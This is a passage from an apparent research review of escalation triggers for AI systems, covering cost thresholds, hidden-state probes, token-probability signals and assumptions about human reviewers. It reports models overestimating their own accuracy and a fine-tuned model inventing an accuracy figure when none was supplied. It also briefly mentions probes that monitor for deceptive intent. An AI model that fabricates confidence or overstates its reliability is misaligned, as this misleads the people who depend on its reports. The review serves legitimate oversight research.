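Correcting the score from 0.95 to 0.85 would warn the operator about these errors but wouldn't catch any of them, because the corrected score is still above 0.75. Reviewing all 700 cases would cost 700 and avoid errors worth 420. To do better, the operator needs a signal that distinguishes cases within the group. If a signal picked out 140 cases containing 70 of the errors, reviewing those cases would cost 140 and save 280. Associated hallucinations, in which a model recalls a strong but wrong association, are likely to end up in a group like the 700, because probes barely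 separate them from right answers.

Shaikh identifies "confidently wrong" predictions as the main failure of self-escalation and proves a bound on a system's extra loss compared with the best possible use of the same signal. The bound depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. It is relative to what the signal allows, so it doesn't cover errors that the signal can't reveal.

*DoC* (2026) shows how large this gap can be in a test on emergency medical conversations, where a model could either commit to a diagnosis or defer the decision as the conversation went on. When the system trained for this task deferred, the diagnosis it would otherwise have given was wrong 82.9 percent of the time, so a deferral was good evidence of a problem. Yet the system deferred on only 34.7 percent of its wrong diagnoses, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol deferred on 32.5 and 22.9 percent of theirs.

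### Models already have thresholds of their own

A developer can ask the model whether to act or escalate, instead of comparing a score with a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The prompt included a relevant statistic and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

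For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating the escalation rate to the stated accuracy. They call the accuracy at which the fitted escalation rate is 50 percent the model's implicit threshold. It ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which means that, according to the fitted lines, these two models would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent.

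The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. Under the cost rule, a 53 percent threshold suits errors that cost about twice as much as a review, and a 91 percent threshold suits errors that cost about eleven times as much. But someone who swaps one model for another may change the policy without knowing it.

The researchers then removed the statistic and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. The inference is indirect, because removing the statistic may change how often a model escalates for reasons unrelated to its confidence. Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimates for single conditions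 ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

To see whether models can follow a given cost rule, the researchers told them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75 percent and acted when it was above. Reasoning and stated costs worked best together:

| Prompt | Correct decisions, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct decisions, GPT-5-mini |
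|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that copy the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on a movie-recommendation task that was not in its training data. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made one up, and correct decisions fell to about 84 percent.

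So the model had learned to apply the rule to a number it was given, but not to produce that number itself. A calibrated probe could provide the number. Comparing it with a threshold takes one line of code, so a developer doesn't need to leave that step to the model.

### A trigger built from hidden states

In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a handover trigger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small open model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if the small model's hidden states look too much like those from its past failures.

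The researchers first ran the small model on a set of practice tasks. They saved its last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt and after each action, and labelled each state by whether the task or the current subgoal succeeded. The score for a new state $h$ is the difference between two squared distances:

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h), \qquad d^2_y(h) = (z-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_y)$$

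Here $z$ is the rescaled state, and $\mu_y$ is the average of past states with outcome $y$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how states usually vary around these averages, so a gap counts for less in a direction where states vary a lot. Suppose past successes average (0, 0), past failures average (2, 0), and states vary equally in both directions. A new state at (1.5, 1) has a squared distance of 3.25 from the success average and 1.25 from the failure average. Its score is 3.25 − 1.25 = 2, which means it is closer to the failures.

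If the states for each outcome form bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, the score is twice the log-odds of failure, plus a constant. One could then, in principle, convert the score to a probability and apply the cost rule. The researchers instead set the thresholds to hand over a chosen share of tasks, which only requires the score to rank tasks well. They apply one threshold before the small model starts and another after every action, and Opus keeps control once it has taken over.

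On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 37.40 percent of tasks alone. The full system completed 73.66 percent and cost 19.2 percent less than using Opus for everything, which completed 72.90 percent. Across four small models, the system scored 6.55 to 11.94 points higher than random escalation at about the same rate.

The trigger accounts for only part of this. The system also includes a manager, run on Opus, that splits tasks into subgoals, and a check on Opus after the handover. With the manager and escalation but without the check, success was 67.94 percent, about 5 points below Opus alone. The results for random escalation closely match a mixture of Opus runs and small-model runs with the manager, so random escalation apparently didn't benefit from the check either. For this model, choosing which tasks to hand over, and when, may therefore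 add about 6 points (67.94 against 61.72) rather than the reported 11.94.

The signal was only modestly predictive. During a task, the score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.609 for Nemotron-3 and 0.575 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.488 and 0.540 for token probabilities. Before the task, the score was more accurate, with AUROCs between 0.600 and 0.770 across the four small models. Its AUROC for Nemotron-3 was 0.749, compared with 0.575 for token probabilities, but for Qwen3.8-27B token probabilities were more accurate, at 0.671 compared with 0.600.

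The timing of handovers also mattered. On the tasks that the system escalated most often, the success rate was 64.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the handover times. Even a weak score can evidently be more useful than handing over at random.

The system also handed over 64.1 percent of its tasks. That is acceptable when the receiver is another model, but if the receiver were a person, the system would save them little work. The score estimates whether the small model will fail, but not whether the receiver will succeed. Wang and colleagues note that escalating may not help when both agents struggle with the same task. Under the cost rule, a handover is worthwhile only if the receiver's chance of being right on that case exceeds the model's by more than $r/e$.

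### What output signals achieve without hidden states

Agents can also use token probabilities alone to decide when to hand over a step. In *ReDAct*, by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), a smaller model proposes each action, and a larger model chooses the action instead if the proposal's tokens are too improbable. On simulated household tasks described in text, handing about 15 percent of steps from Qwen3-80B to GPT-5.2 raised the success rate from 68.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for GPT-5.2 alone. Handing over steps at random reached 77.0 percent, so most of the gain came from using the larger model for some steps, and selecting those steps by token probability added about 4 points.

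On steps that another model had graded, the average entropy of the action's tokens predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.710. The entropy of the reasoning before the action was much less useful, with an AUROC of 0.596.

Research on content moderation comes closer to addressing human review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict when a model's moderation decision is wrong. The classifier uses token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and two extra labels that let the model mark the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. They did not use hidden states because they wanted a method that also works for closed models.

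The test on written posts included 150 wrong decisions for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, the best simple baseline used the probability gap between the top two labels and sent 331 of about 900 cases to review, while the classifier sent 148. The published F1 scores imply that the baseline caught about 117 of the errors and the classifier about 105, so the classifier caught nearly as many with less than half the reviews.

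The reported fall in cost, from $132 to $38, is harder to accept because the paper's formula credits every caught error twice. It charges only for missed errors, but also subtracts the cost of each caught one. Applied to the 1,000 cases above, it would give a cost of −160 instead of 440. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio the team used, then trusting every decision costs 150, the baseline about 245 and the classifier about 140. The classifier is clearly the better trigger, but with reviews this expensive, it saves only about 10 compared with trusting every decision.

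The two "inconclusive" labels distinguish cases where the model lacks evidence from cases the policy doesn't cover. The team can send the first kind to a senior reviewer and rewrite the policy to address the second. A probe's correctness score of 0.3 doesn't show which kind of case it is.

Whether hidden states would improve such a classifier depends on the task. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined everything available from the prompt and output, including the text, token scores and agreement between samples, and then added a hidden-state score. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the output features also included the model's full response, Llama's gain was 0.039. On a task of detecting invented catalogue numbers for security weaknesses, the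 gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The catalogue numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little to improve.

Unlike any output signal, hidden states can be read by a probe before the model has produced any output. *Detection Without Correction* presents this as the main practical use for probes, for instance to block a risky medical or legal answer or to trigger a document search before the model answers.

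### From benchmarks to real reviewers

*HARISSA*, by Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), is the closest test of using a hidden-state signal to send cases to people. It is designed for organisations such as clinics that run a small model on their own hardware because patient data must not leave the building. They can't send questions to a larger model in the cloud, so a question the small model can't answer goes to a person.

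The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B so that its hidden states would predict correctness, then trained one probe on the end of the prompt and another on the end of the answer. If the second probe's estimate for a quick answer is too low, the model tries again with long reasoning. If the estimate is still too low, the system defers.

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.63, and one at the end of the answer reached 0.83. A classifier that read only the question reached 0.53, so the probes did more than recognise questions that look hard. Fine-tuning added 0.12 to the later probe's AUROC, so part of its signal came from that training.

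The system deferred 8.7 percent of the questions. This removed 32 percent of its wrong answers, nearly four times as many as random deferral would have removed. The system's accuracy before deferral was 85.7 percent, so about half of the deferred answers were wrong, and about one in ten of the answers it delivered were still wrong. At a deferral rate of 10 percent, the probe left fewer wrong answers than three standard confidence signals in five of six comparisons.

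No clinician answered the deferred questions; Alkiek and colleagues removed them from the count of delivered errors. Researchers do not appear to have published a trial, in medicine or elsewhere, in which they used a hidden-state estimate of correctness to send live cases to people and measured what those people then did.

Probes are more developed for a related use, safety monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research on probes as low-compute monitors for misuse, high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. These probes suggest that reading hidden states during normal use is feasible, but detecting a dangerous conversation is a different task from detecting a wrong answer.

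Studies of other signals also tend to assume how reviewers will perform. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and used the systems' stated confidence to decide which verdicts a clinician should check. They assumed the clinician would be right 90 percent of the time. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. Meeting a reliability target of 76 percent required review of 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. The researchers attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which better separated right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.681, against 0.601 for GPT-5.4).

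The assumed reviewer also limits what any signal can achieve. If the model handles a share $c$ of the cases with accuracy $a$, and reviewers handle the rest with accuracy $a_h$, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

In the audits, the model's accuracy on the cases it kept was always below 90 percent, so no threshold could make the whole system more accurate than the reviewer, who was right 90 percent of the time. To reach a target of 85 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of cases to the reviewer. In the example with 1,000 cases, the model keeps 700 and gets 95 percent of them right. If the reviewer gets 90 percent of the other 300 right, overall reliability is 93.5 percent. The reviewer's 30 errors raise the total cost from 440 to 560.

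Even 90 percent may be optimistic, since the escalated cases are the hardest for the model and may be hard for people too. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses a lower figure of 70 percent, which is also an assumption. Its system sent 27.7 percent of cases to review, which cut the wrong outputs it accepted from about 1,425 to 564. If reviewers corrected 70 percent of the 861 errors they received, 258 would remain. Adding the 564 that the system accepted gives a total of about 822 errors.

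### What can go wrong in use

The first obstacle is that most commercial services don't expose hidden states. Wang and colleagues tried to get around this by using the small open model to check Opus's work after a handover. Every three steps, the small model reads what Opus has done and proposes its own next action. If the small model's hidden state resembles those from past failures, the system discards Opus's next action and asks Opus to reconsider. On the 31 tasks where this happened, the success rate was 64.5 percent, against 48.4 percent for the same tasks without the check, a difference of five tasks. The method also relies on the assumption that whatever is difficult for the small model is difficult for the large one.

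A threshold can also stop working as intended. Piatrashyn and colleagues set theirs using episodes that the small model completed alone. When the larger model stepped in, it changed the situations the small model faced afterwards, which changed the distribution of the small model's scores. The effect was small in their tests.

Ordinary sampling error can be more serious. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on one half of their cases and required statistical evidence from the other half that it met the target. Across a range of targets, only 46 percent of the thresholds passed. When they aimed 5 points above the target in the first half, 95 percent passed, but this required more reviews. They also require a new test whenever the model, its tools or the kind of case changes. A threshold on a probe's score would need retesting after the same changes.

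Some scores take too few distinct values to allow the threshold that the costs require. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values in the audits, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to review. Probe scores usually take more values, but calibration can merge them. After Alkiek and colleagues calibrated the probability they used for deferral, it took few distinct values.

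Reviewers also have limited time. If they can take only 200 of the 1,000 cases, the best policy is to send them the 100 scored 0.3 and any 100 of those scored 0.6, which catches 110 errors and costs 500. The score then only has to rank the cases, because the number of available reviewers sets the cut-off. But on a day with twice as many difficult cases, a fixed limit on reviews lets more errors through, while a fixed score threshold creates a queue.

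Finally, Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed costs ignore differences in the severity of errors and in reviewers' expertise. The rule can account for severity if someone estimates the cost of an error in each case. If a review costs 1 and the reviewer is always right, an error that costs 4 gives a threshold of 0.75, and one that costs 100 gives 0.99. At 0.99, the system has to distinguish answers that are right 99 percent of the time from those that are right 98 percent of the time, and a developer would need thousands of graded answers to check that it can. Confident misconceptions are also hardest to detect at such high scores. Where an error could do the most harm, it may be safer to send every case to a person, whatever the score.
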